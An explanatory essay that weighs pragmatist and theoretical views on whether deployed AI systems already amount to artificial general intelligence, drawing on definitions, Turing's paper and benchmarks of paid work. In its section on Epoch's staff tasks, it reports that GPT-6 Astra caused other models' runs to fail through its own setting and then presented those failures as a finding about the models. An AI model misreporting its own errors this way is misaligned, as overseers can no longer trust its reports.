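# Does general intelligence already exist in deployed AI systems? The pragmatist and theoretical views

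## What the dispute is about

Researchers and companies use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for an AI system with broad ability, as opposed to one that does a single job, but they define it differently. Some definitions require competence at most human mental tasks, and others require the capacity to learn new tasks. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. These differences hardly mattered when no system came near meeting any of the definitions, but they matter now that products on general sale write software and help prove theorems. OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" when the company released a new model in September 2026. Musser wrote that month in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that some older definitions would date AGI's arrival to several years ago,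 while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

### One model, many jobs

Products such as ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input into an output. Developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, adjusting the numbers slightly after each guess so that later guesses are closer to the actual next word. They then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems in steps.

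Earlier AI systems each did one thing, partly because of the inputs and outputs they could handle. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, took in a chess position and returned a move. An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. The novelist Robin Sloan (2026), in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, went through landmark systems from the Mark I Perceptron to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and noted, in lines that Willison (2026) reposted, that people had trained each one for a particular purpose.

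LLMs are also trained on one task, predicting text, but people write about subjects as different as organic chemistry, tenancy law and how to console a friend. A network that predicts all of this well has to pick up regularities from all of it. Users also make their requests in text, so they can ask for a new kind of job by describing it, usually without anyone having to build or retrain anything.

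Alan Turing (1950) pointed out in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that a digital computer is a universal machine, meaning that with enough storage and time it can do the work of any other computer. But somebody must write a new program for each job. General-purpose hardware is therefore as old as the computer, and LLMs added a general-purpose program that people can instruct in plain language.

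How much general ability a system gains by mastering language is already disputed. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser interviewed, calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity along the way. Evidence from humans gives this claim little support, because people who lose their language to brain damage can still do math and play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that LLMs have no such clean division between language and reasoning.

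People seldom use a bare model. An agent is a model that takes many steps towards a goal. The model writes out an action, such as a web search or a command, other software carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats. That software, called the harness, also controls the model's tools, its memory and the information it receives between steps, and it can greatly affect performance. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports a gap of 37 percentage points between the scores OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got on the same problems through different interfaces. Anyone who asks whether "the system" is generally intelligent has to decide whether the harness counts as part of it.

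Scores of this kind come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many early benchmarks were human exams. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objected in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that such tests cannot distinguish a machine that regurgitates its training data from one with flexible ability. People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, so a person's exam result is some evidence of wider competence. Researchers need to show that the same correlation holds for machines before they can interpret a machine's score in this way.

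### Useful, or intelligent?

Arguments about AGI often conflate whether a system is useful across many tasks with whether it has general intelligence. A smartphone is useful in nearly every trade, but few people would credit it with a mind. A system could also have every ability that a definition requires and still go unused because it costs too much or the law forbids its use. For that reason, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), in *Position*, would judge a system by what it can do and leave deployment out of the definition. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at UC San Diego go further. According to Erika Johnson's summary of their 2026 essay, they treat speed, efficiency and profitability as possible results of general intelligence, not as part of it.

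Evidence that helps answer one question can therefore do little to answer the other. The hours of labor a system saves, for example, are good evidence that it is useful but weak evidence of how it would perform on a problem unlike any it had encountered.

The question of whether AGI already exists in deployed systems has four main answers. One is that the systems are general enough to use, which either settles the question or makes it unimportant. Sloan comes close to this view, writing that generality is here and that "we can proceed to new questions". Chen and colleagues make the stronger claim that current LLMs have human-level general intelligence by the same standards people apply to one another.

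Valerio Capraro, Gary Marcus and Walter Quattrociocchi disagree, arguing that something essential is missing. Capraro says that scoring well on a benchmark is not the same as being able to cope with novelty, and that two systems can reach the same answer in quite different ways, in a list of reasons reproduced in the New Savanna blog post *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026).

The remaining answer is that human-level ability is the wrong test. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence in machines or in people. In Gopnik's account, abilities trade off against each other. Young children, for example, plan badly for the same reason that they learn fast and flexibly.

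Neither the pragmatists, who judge by worthwhile use, nor the theorists, who start from what general intelligence is, agree among themselves. Chen and colleagues argue from theory that it already exists, Marcus argues from theory that it does not, and Gopnik rejects the question. On the practical side, when a reporter asked Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, whether the "AGI era" remark was a formal declaration, he replied, according to Huxiu, that AGI had become more of a spiritual concept. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026), in *The term AGI is almost useless*, grants that the first ChatGPT was "clearly 'general'" in some meaningful way, though below human level in most respects, but would rather drop the term.

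### Turing's substitute question

Turing opened his 1950 paper with the question "Can machines think?" He wrote that answering it from the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often if a machine took the man's part.

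Typing hides the players' voices and appearance but lets the interrogator ask about almost anything, and Turing's sample questions include a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. The sample answer to the sum is off by a hundred, and Turing later remarks that a machine in the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He thought the original question, whether machines can think, was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but expected the use of words to change so much by the end of the century that people could speak of thinking machines without being contradicted.

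Both camps claim support from Turing's paper. The pragmatists follow him in replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of what they can do. Morris and colleagues agree with Turing that these are separate matters, and say that what a machine can do is easier to measure and more important. But they reject the imitation game because people are too easy to fool. Andrew Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, has proposed a replacement called the "Turing-AGI Test". The theorists who say that general intelligence already exists think Turing was asking the same question they are. Chen and colleagues place adequate conversation on the lowest of three tiers of evidence for general intelligence, and current models have passed as human in some trials of the game.

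Neither reading is quite fair to the text. The game has little to do with usefulness, because the interrogator may not demand practical demonstrations and a witness can win by being charming. A theorist who infers intelligence from success in the game also takes a step that Turing did not spell out, since he offered the game as a substitute for the question about thinking, not as proof of an answer.

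The paper also gives some support to critics of human comparison. Turing considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and called it "a very strong one". He replied only that the objection would not apply to a machine that played the game well. Success in the game would therefore be some evidence of thinking, but a machine that failed might still think. Pei Wang (2007) quotes this passage in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that Wang still updates, when discussing the complaint that human-based definitions of AGI are anthropocentric.

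### Where the term came from

The earliest known user of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races. Gubrud meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His main criterion was that they could replace people at work, from running a mine to planning a battle. They did not have to resemble a brain or be conscious.

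AI researchers took no notice, and some of them reinvented the term about five years later. Ben Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious AI projects around 2002 and needed a title. "Real AI" seemed too provocative. "Strong AI" implied that everyone else's work was weak, and the philosopher John Searle had already used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind. Goertzel emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The word "general" had another advantage, which was that it recalled the *g* factor, the general ability that psychologists infer from the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others.

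The name "artificial general intelligence" set one group of researchers apart from the rest of AI. In *Artificial general intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) contrasted the group's work with "run-of-the-mill" AI research, which did not aim directly at building general intelligence. Money and prestige went to programs for single problems. Goertzel said in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013) that a main goal of the name was to make it easier to attract funds and collaborators. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the term was "a pejorative" because it made everybody else's research look frivolous, and that many of the narrow projects later helped the field advance. About 40 researchers came to a first workshop in 2006. According to Wang, they had no agreed definition of AGI but shared a conviction that intelligence should be studied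 as a whole.

Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2007 that "general" meant having the potential to solve any problem "given proper experience", not being able to solve every problem. This emphasizes learning, whereas Gubrud had emphasized replacing people.

The two origins therefore give different tests. A model that can both draft a lease and debug a program is clearly not the single-purpose AI that Goertzel's circle was reacting against. But that doesn't settle whether it could replace a person in essentially any phase of industry, or whether it has the potential to learn any task. The people who named AGI also disagree about whether it exists yet. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* (2026) reports that the physicist who first used the term has said AGI is already here. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal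 AGI"* reports that Legg gave even odds that an agent able to do the cognitive tasks most people typically do would exist by 2028. Goertzel tried GPT-6 Astra and told Musser that it lacked a creative spark.

### Generality and level

How well a system performs is separate from how many kinds of task it can attempt, and "human-level" describes only the first. A pocket calculator does arithmetic faster and more accurately than any human, but it does nothing else. Early LLMs could attempt many kinds of task but did most of them clumsily.

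Morris and colleagues turned this into a grid. Its placements date from September 2023 and are only approximate.

| Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
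| Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none |
| Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| Superhuman: better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none |

(Calculator software sits on a row below all of these, under "No AI".)

The dimensions are distinct but linked, because Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance. If G(*p*) is the share of cognitive tasks on which a system does at least as well as *p* percent of skilled adults, then G can only fall or stay the same as *p* rises. For a calculator, G is tiny at every value of *p*. For the ChatGPT of 2023, it was large when *p* was low but much smaller at *p* = 50. "Competent AGI" requires the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, so G(50) has to exceed one half.

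Written this way, some disagreements about AGI are about where to set *p*. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that the LLMs of the day were already AGI because they could do so many things. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that writes code or does math without being reliably correct is not yet good enough for its breadth to count. The two sides could have agreed on the quality of every answer GPT-4 gave and still disagreed about whether it was AGI.

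Even with *p* settled, someone has to choose the tasks and the people to compare the system with. Scientific American noted that the DeepMind proposal left open which tasks to use and how many a system must perform to count as general. Todd observes in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers fill most jobs with specialists, not randomly chosen people. A model that drafts contracts better than the average adult may do it worse than any lawyer a client would consider hiring.

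## The argument that present systems are general enough to use

A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer may be glad of a chatbot's help with a lease, even if every lawyer in town would do better. Pragmatists start from cases like this. Different people have supplied different parts of their argument, which amounts to four premises and a conclusion:

1. A single model can take on a very wide range of tasks, including many that its developers never trained it to do.
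2. It does enough of them well enough to give people worthwhile results.
3. A system with that much breadth and competence is general in the ordinary sense of the word, and the ordinary sense is the one that matters.
4. Intelligence is a matter of what a system can do, however it does it.

Therefore artificial general intelligence already exists, in products that anyone can buy.

The more modest conclusion that the products are general enough to use depends only on the premises about breadth and worthwhile results. The claim that AGI exists also depends on the premises about the word "general" and the nature of intelligence, which are harder to defend.

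### Breadth

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the leading models of the day were general in five ways. The models had trained on any topic that people write about online. They could do many kinds of tasks, from summarizing to customer support. Some handled images and sound as well as text, and a few were connected to robots. The models could converse in dozens of languages, and translate between pairs of languages even when their training data had no example translations for those pairs. Finally, users could teach them a new task in the prompt with a few examples or just a description.

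Researchers call this last ability in-context learning. The model's parameters stay fixed, and only its input text changes. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig emphasized this ability because it extends a model's range from the tasks in its training data to any task that someone can describe. One of their examples was a request for "equiantonyms", defined in the prompt as opposites with the same number of letters.

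They compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognized as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but its operators could program it with loops and conditional instructions, which the earlier Differential Analyzer lacked. Later computers were faster and had more memory, but ENIAC was already general. The comparison is a good answer to the view that a general system must also be polished. It gives less support for calling the models intelligent, since ENIAC was general-purpose and nobody needs to call it intelligent.

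Breadth is also easy to overestimate. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) points out that an LLM returns a concrete answer to any prompt from any line of work, but only someone who knows that work can tell whether the answer is useful. A list of the tasks a model will attempt is therefore weak evidence of breadth. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the stronger claim that models performed competently at "pretty much any information task" that humans can do in language and that has a measurable result. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023) that this was plainly false, and listed exceptions such as cross-examining a hostile witness and understanding a full-length book. They were right about the models of 2023, but the pragmatist argument requires competence only across a very wide range of tasks.

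### Why predicting text might take broad knowledge

The breadth of LLMs surprised the people who built them. In 2015, Agüera y Arcas led a Google team that worked on next-word suggestions for Android's phone keyboard. In his book *What Is Intelligence?* (published online by Antikythera), he recalls that researchers already considered text prediction "AI complete", meaning that doing it properly would require general intelligence, so they expected their models would always be mediocre. In 2026 he told Musser that language is "AGI-complete", using the same idea to draw the opposite conclusion, that the models gained general ability as they became good at prediction.

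His examples show why this is plausible. A model must know two facts and divide to complete a sentence about the height of Mount Kilimanjaro in stacked pennies. It needs some everyday physics to say what happened to the keyboard when the cat knocked over a glass of water. In a story about Jen, who has not gone outside for days after her dog's death, her friends decide to do something about it. A sensible ending depends on what the friends think Jen is feeling.

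The word "complete" comes from the theory of computation, where a problem is complete for a class if every other problem in the class can be converted into it. A written question with five possible answers can easily be converted into a prediction problem by having the model calculate how probable each answer is as a continuation of the text and counting the most probable one as its choice. Guessing would score about 20 percent on such questions, and perfect understanding would score 100. A perfect predictor would therefore pass any test that someone can put into words. Agüera y Arcas limits the claim to tasks that people can do at a keyboard, which excludes folding laundry but includes most of what people did on their laptops during the pandemic.

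However, no actual model predicts perfectly, and training rewards average success over all kinds of text, most of it easy to predict. Counting which words follow "Humpty" is enough to supply the next one. *Building AGI Using Language Models*, an essay that discusses GPT-3, also argues that language encodes information about the whole world, but that the training objective gives much more weight to large features of the text, such as grammar. Suppose that one blank in twenty is hard, and that a model improves from 20 to 80 percent on the hard ones. Its overall score rises by only three points (0.05 × 60). A small gain in the overall score can therefore reflect a large gain in knowledge, and a model with a good score can still have large gaps in what it knows.

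*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested whether models that predict well have learned the rules behind their data. The researchers gave a trained model a small amount of information about a new task and observed how it extrapolated. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics, for example, should extrapolate in line with Newtonian forces. On the board game Othello and a set of lattice problems, the models' extrapolations only weakly reflected the true underlying state and tended to follow which moves were legal next. Models that did better on this test also did better after further training on new tasks that relied on the same underlying rules.

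Prediction can thus succeed by a shortcut that fails when the task changes. It is less clear how far this applies to commercial LLMs, because they train on varied text, where a shortcut fails much more often. Agüera y Arcas told an interviewer from MIT's Poggio Lab that LLMs do many things that require some model of the world, and that the useful question is how well that world model generalizes. He expects an LLM trained on text alone to have a poorer grasp of three-dimensional space than one also trained on video. The "AGI-complete" claim is therefore a reason to expect breadth, but each ability still has to be tested.

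### Worthwhile results

In *2026: This is AGI* (2026), Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital define AGI as "the ability to figure things out". They disclaim the authority to propose a technical definition and offer a "functional" one, in which whether a system gets something done matters more than how. Sequoia is a major investor in OpenAI, as Liu points out in *Greenland and the limits of Artificial General Intelligence*, so Grady and Huang have an interest in the answer.

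Grady and Huang name three ingredients. The first is knowledge, which a model gains in pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. The original ChatGPT relied on this in 2022. The second is reasoning, which comes from letting a model compute for longer before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 began to do in late 2024. The third is iteration, the ability to keep working through many steps and correct mistakes along the way. They associate iteration with coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which they thought had crossed a threshold of capability in the weeks before they wrote.

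Their main example is a founder who asks an agent to find someone to run relations with software developers, who must impress senior engineers and enjoy being on Twitter. The agent first searches LinkedIn for people with relevant job titles at competing companies. It finds hundreds of profiles but cannot tell from titles who is good at the job. It then searches YouTube for conference talks, finds more than 50 speakers and keeps those whose talks drew a strong response. It checks their Twitter accounts and finds that half are inactive or repost company material, while about a dozen have a real following.

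Next the agent checks which of the dozen have been posting less over the past three months, since this can be a sign that someone is losing interest in their job. That leaves three names. One has just announced a new role, and another runs a company that has just raised money. The third works at a company that recently laid off marketing staff, and her latest talk was about the startup's field. The agent drafts her an email suggesting a casual conversation, completing the whole task in 31 minutes.

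The story shows what iteration adds to a chatbot. When one method fails, the agent tries another without waiting for instructions. The story is weaker evidence that the results are worthwhile, because Grady and Huang name neither the founder nor the agent and stop before the candidate replies. If the agent passed over the best person for the job because their Twitter account was quiet, the founder would never find out. Grady and Huang admit that agents invent facts, lose context and sometimes "charge confidently down exactly the wrong path", and in January 2026 they estimated that an agent could work reliably for about 30 minutes. Coding, their first example, may also make the technology look more capable than it is. A commenter on *AGI is Here*, an online post by someone who uses the models mainly for programming, objected that the models are much less competent at other tasks.

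The economist Tyler Cowen based his view on his own use of the models. In Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), written when OpenAI released o3, he wrote "I think it is AGI, seriously" and told readers to ask it lots of questions. He dismissed benchmarks and said he knew AGI when he saw it. In a follow-up, Marginal Revolution's *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025), he gave some of his questions, including why the novelist Roberto Bolaño's prose is so electrifying, why early paintings by David Burliuk cost more than late ones, and how Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee. Cowen thought even human experts would struggle to match o3's answers, and said he had talked with the man at the center of the Burliuk market.

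Cowen can reasonably judge whether such answers are useful to him. But all three questions call for a short essay, which is what LLMs do best, and none has an answer key. The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* cited o3's result on a set of unfamiliar puzzles as conclusive evidence against him.

Marcus has objected to claims of this kind mainly by pointing to errors. In 2023, Marcus and Davis wrote that LLMs could not count, multiply five-digit numbers or reliably follow the rules of chess, although their training data presumably explained how to do all of these. The models also made things up when they wrote biographies. After Cowen's post, Marcus's *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy* (2025) cited a test in which o3 got only about 87 percent of a set of additions right, while many ordinary programs would get them all right.

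One pragmatist reply is that such examples soon go out of date. Agüera y Arcas complained to the Poggio Lab that people still cite problems that models always failed a year earlier but now fail only 1 percent of the time. He also sees a double standard in critics who treat one failure by a machine as proof that it lacks a model of the world, since nobody concludes that about people when a person fails a brain teaser. He considers both humans and LLMs "jagged", with strengths and weaknesses in different areas.

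He is right that a single failure proves little, and the arithmetic errors of 2023 and 2025 are poor evidence about the products of late 2026. But users also need to know when to trust an answer, which is easier with a calculator because they know in advance what it is for. The business professor Ethan Mollick, in a passage reposted by Willison (2025), called o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 a credible "Jagged AGI", superhuman in some areas but so unreliable in others that it often takes human expertise to tell which is which.

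Liu, an AI scientist and investor, encountered a worse kind of failure in January 2026. He asked ChatGPT 5.2 and other models to analyze the crisis over Greenland and gave them a screenshot of its Wikipedia page. They responded that the page was a fabrication. When he cited news reports, ChatGPT responded that he should relax because the crisis was not real. This is only one person's test of one event, but an agent that can "figure things out" ought to do well in this situation, since the models had been given the evidence and only had to revise their answer.

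*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) formalizes this problem by measuring an agent's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks, μ. An LLM can score highly when μ reflects the prompts and benchmarks people have produced so far, but that doesn't guarantee a high score under a different μ. A pragmatist can accept this point, because most people's tasks resemble tasks other people have had before.

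Agüera y Arcas concedes that memory is another limit. A leading model can now take in a text about as long as *The Lord of the Rings* at once, but he does not think this amounts to long-term memory. Over a long exchange, models lose track of which instructions have replaced earlier ones. Agents partly make up for this by writing notes to files, as a person with memory problems might keep a notebook.

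The premise about worthwhile results therefore holds best for people who can check the work. A lawyer can use a model's draft of a lease and correct its mistakes, but a tenant, who needs the draft more, is less able to spot them.

### The ordinary sense of "general"

Sloan's argument depends very little on how well the systems perform. Other definitions of AGI use words such as "valuable", "work" and "human", whose meanings people also dispute, so Sloan proposes reading "general" plainly. LLMs count as general because they do a great many things, whereas earlier systems did one. On this reading, AGI arrived in 2020 with the OpenAI paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Sloan says that GPT-3 beat specially trained models on a wide range of language tasks in that paper. This overstates the results, in which GPT-3 sometimes matched the best of those models and only occasionally beat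 them. Sloan also has no doubt that the paper's authors would have called the models of 2026 AGI if they had seen them just after publishing it.

Sloan admits that LLMs cannot operate in the physical world and fail at many purely symbolic tasks. In Sloan's terms, they have great "immediate" generality but lack the "eventual" generality of a diligent person who can work out an unfamiliar puzzle. Sloan thinks the AGI label applies anyway, and offers a rule: "if you find yourself parsing different flavors of generality, it's AGI".

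The rule is flawed as an argument because it counts any careful objection as a concession. Wang and Goertzel defined "general" in 2007 by the potential to solve problems with experience, which is closer to Sloan's eventual generality than to immediate generality, so critics did not invent the distinction to avoid admitting defeat. The plain meaning of "general" supports Sloan only if it is the range of things a system can do now.

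In 2023, Marcus and Davis accused Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of defining AGI by weaker criteria than the classical ones, and reported that Legg agreed. Marcus accused Cowen of ignoring the existing definitions and offering no argument in their place. Marcus's own definition, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, requires flexible and general intelligence, with resourcefulness and reliability at least comparable to a human's.

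Agüera y Arcas and Norvig appealed to the everyday meanings of "general" and "intelligence", and proposed a scorecard with many dimensions instead of a yes-or-no test. But a scorecard sets no threshold for general intelligence, so it cannot by itself support the claim that AGI is "already here".

Sequoia's definition of AGI as the ability to figure things out has a similar gap, because it gives no condition under which a system would not qualify. A chess program would qualify if figuring out some things were enough, and no human would if it required figuring out everything. Grady and Huang do not specify which things count or how often an agent must succeed, so their admission that agents still fail has no bearing on their verdict. They suggest checking whether a customer can "hire" an agent, but an agent that does only one job might pass.

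Other pragmatists have tried to supply a test that a system could fail. Every's *Toward a Definition of AGI* proposes that AGI will exist when people decide it is better never to turn their agents off. Anyone can observe whether this happens, but the decision depends heavily on running costs and convenience, and people already leave unintelligent devices such as internet routers on all year.

Ng's Turing-AGI Test is a better standard. According to Lao Động's *Andrew Ng proposes the Turing-AGI test to redefine AGI*, an AI system and a skilled person each get a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser, email and Zoom, and do real work tasks over several days. The system fails if it does the work worse than the person. Passing requires much more than producing worthwhile results, so a pragmatist who adopts the test can no longer declare AGI based on usefulness alone.

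### Tool or intelligence

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expected people to resist their conclusion for four reasons. The first was skepticism about tests, which they considered healthy because developers often train models narrowly for the exams the models then pass. The others were commitment to rival theories of intelligence, a wish to see humans as special, and worry about the economic consequences. These may explain why some people reject the conclusion, but they don't show that those people are wrong about LLMs.

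Agüera y Arcas and Norvig have a more substantial answer to rival theories. Some critics say that a system must manipulate explicit symbols to be intelligent. If they mean that a neural network cannot pass a well-designed test of intelligence, then a network that passes refutes the claim. If they mean that the network would not be intelligent even if it passed, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply that passing should be enough, and that anyone who disagrees should improve the test.

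Marcus and Davis argue that a technology can have many uses without being a general intelligence, and they give two examples. Engineers developed graphics processors for video games, and people later used them to train neural networks and mine cryptocurrency. Researchers built the World Wide Web to share scientific papers, and it now carries much of the world's shopping. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) instead describe LLMs as a technology that, like writing, lets people use information that others have accumulated. Shalizi (2025), a coauthor of that paper, calls them "a new form of information retrieval".

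Agüera y Arcas and Norvig considered the idea that a model is "just a tool", like a screwdriver, whose purpose comes entirely from its maker or user. They replied that LLMs can write their own prompts and have skills that neither their programmers nor their users imagined. Processors and the Web are poor comparisons here, because somebody has to write a new program for each use of a processor, and people do most of the work on the Web. Sequoia's agent received only a description of the person to find, and chose the steps itself. Retrieval is also a strained description of a system that proves a theorem nobody had proved before, although Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026), in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, attribute the early cases to rapid recombination of existing techniques.

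The tool objection is stronger when it concerns goals. The founder decided that the company needed a new employee and will decide whether to hire the candidate, while the agent only did the work between those decisions. This counts against the agent's intelligence only if an intelligent system must have purposes of its own. We can't settle that question by showing that the agent is useful, since most employers would prefer an agent that keeps to their purposes.

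Some pragmatists would readily give up the label "AGI". Cowen wrote that he did not mind if others declined to call o3 AGI, as long as they admitted how good it was. Liu would call today's systems "Artificial Narrow Intelligence", but he expects them to add trillions of dollars to the world economy if people give them well-defined tasks and supervise them. He sent Sequoia's essay to his own co-founders to make them more ambitious.

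## How well deployed systems do real work

How much supervision AI systems need is an empirical question, and since 2025 several groups have tried to answer it by giving models samples of paid work. Their results range from near-total failure to near-parity with experts. Models improved quickly over that period, and the groups also chose different tasks, judges and people to compare the models with.

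### Samples of paid work

Two studies from October 2025 gave opposite impressions of how well AI systems do real work. One of them, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), is a benchmark covering 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Its tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and each requires a finished product such as a report or a spreadsheet. Other professionals in the same occupation compare the model's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which. *GDPval* reports that the best models were "approaching industry experts" in quality.

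Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents 240 complete freelance projects. Human evaluators judged whether a client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects.

Both results can be right. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, which suits LLMs. A freelance project may require video, 3D models or working software, and a client can reject all of it if one part is missing.

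*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) is also meant to be broad. More than 250 industry experts helped develop over 1,000 long tasks in 55 subfields. The subfields draw on the US government's classification of occupations but exclude physical industries, and the tasks have outcomes that an evaluator can verify.

Other benchmarks focus on office software. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), an agent operates a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard and has to complete professional tasks that span several applications. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) puts the median time a person needs for one of the 108 tasks at about 1.6 hours. The websites are mock-ups, and a language model plays the user when an agent needs information or permission.

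Shepard and Salimans (2026) drew on workflows from their employer, the automation company Zapier, for *AutomationBench*. A single task may involve a customer database, an inbox, a calendar and a messaging platform. The agent has to find the right commands for each application, follow a policy document and ignore misleading records. According to *AssetForge* (2026), the public set has 600 tasks, with 100 each in finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support.

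In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six models on the regular work of staff at the research group Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the models by the standards that Epoch applies to employees. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

| Measurement | Who or what judges | Human standard | Earlier result | Latest result |
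| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval | Professionals in the occupation | An expert's version of the same product | "Approaching industry experts" (October 2025) | No score in OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra |
| Remote Labor Index | Human evaluators | The freelancer's delivered work | 2.5% of projects (October 2025) | No score in OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra |
| Agents' Last Exam | Checks on verifiable outcomes | Tasks developed with industry experts | Below 1% full passes, hardest tier only (June 2026) | 59.3%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
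| OSWorld 2.0 | A program that inspects the computer's final state | Completion time only | 65.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| AutomationBench | A program that inspects the final records | None; the records must be correct | Below 10% (April 2026) | 41.4%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| Epoch's staff tasks | Epoch, with a rubric | Work acceptable from an employee | 65% of rubric items, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra (October 2026) | None of six models met the standard (November 2026) |

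The September scores come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model. The missing GDPval score matters because OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work. The news site EconoTimes (2026) pointed out that without it, the other results don't show whether Astra meets that definition.

The percentages also measure different things. AutomationBench gives credit only for complete success, so Astra finished about two tasks in five. Astra's OSWorld 2.0 score includes partial credit and covers only the tasks that work without internet access. A model could score about 73% by completing 73 of 100 tasks perfectly and making no progress on the rest, or by completing about three quarters of every task, and an employer would react very differently to those two records.

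On Agents' Last Exam, the June figure of 1 percent is an average over many combinations of model and harness on the hardest tier, whereas the 59 percent OpenAI reported is a single score for its own model at its best setting. The difference between the two figures therefore does not show a leap in performance.

Even so, progress is fast. On AutomationBench, the best score more than quadrupled in five months, and Astra scored more than twice as high as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On OSWorld 2.0, Astra scored only seven points higher than Sol, but it took about 40 minutes per task, compared with Sol's 75. Critics who cite the Remote Labor Index's 2.5 percent against current products are relying on results from agents that are more than a year old.

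Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of the models' work if an employee had handed it in, so Epoch's 65 percent is not the share of tasks the models completed. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set other models' output length limit too low, and 22 percent of the runs returned no answer as a result. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A commenter on the article saw a similar pattern in the Remote Labor Index, where 45.6 percent of failures involved work below professional standard and 35.7 percent involved incomplete or malformed files.

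Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that these newest models also did not meet the employee standard, although they lead Epoch's index of general capability, which combines many benchmarks.

This is a harsh test of the pragmatist premise, which requires only that results be worthwhile, even if someone has to revise them. Managers send back human drafts too, and Hong and colleagues agree that output short of the standard can be helpful. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try. The score therefore reflects work that models still fail at and excludes work they have already taken over.

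The choice of occupations also affects the results. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticize GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or by an official list of occupations. GPT-6.2 Astra leads their benchmark, which has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. They left out government and real estate because many tasks do not justify the price of the best models.

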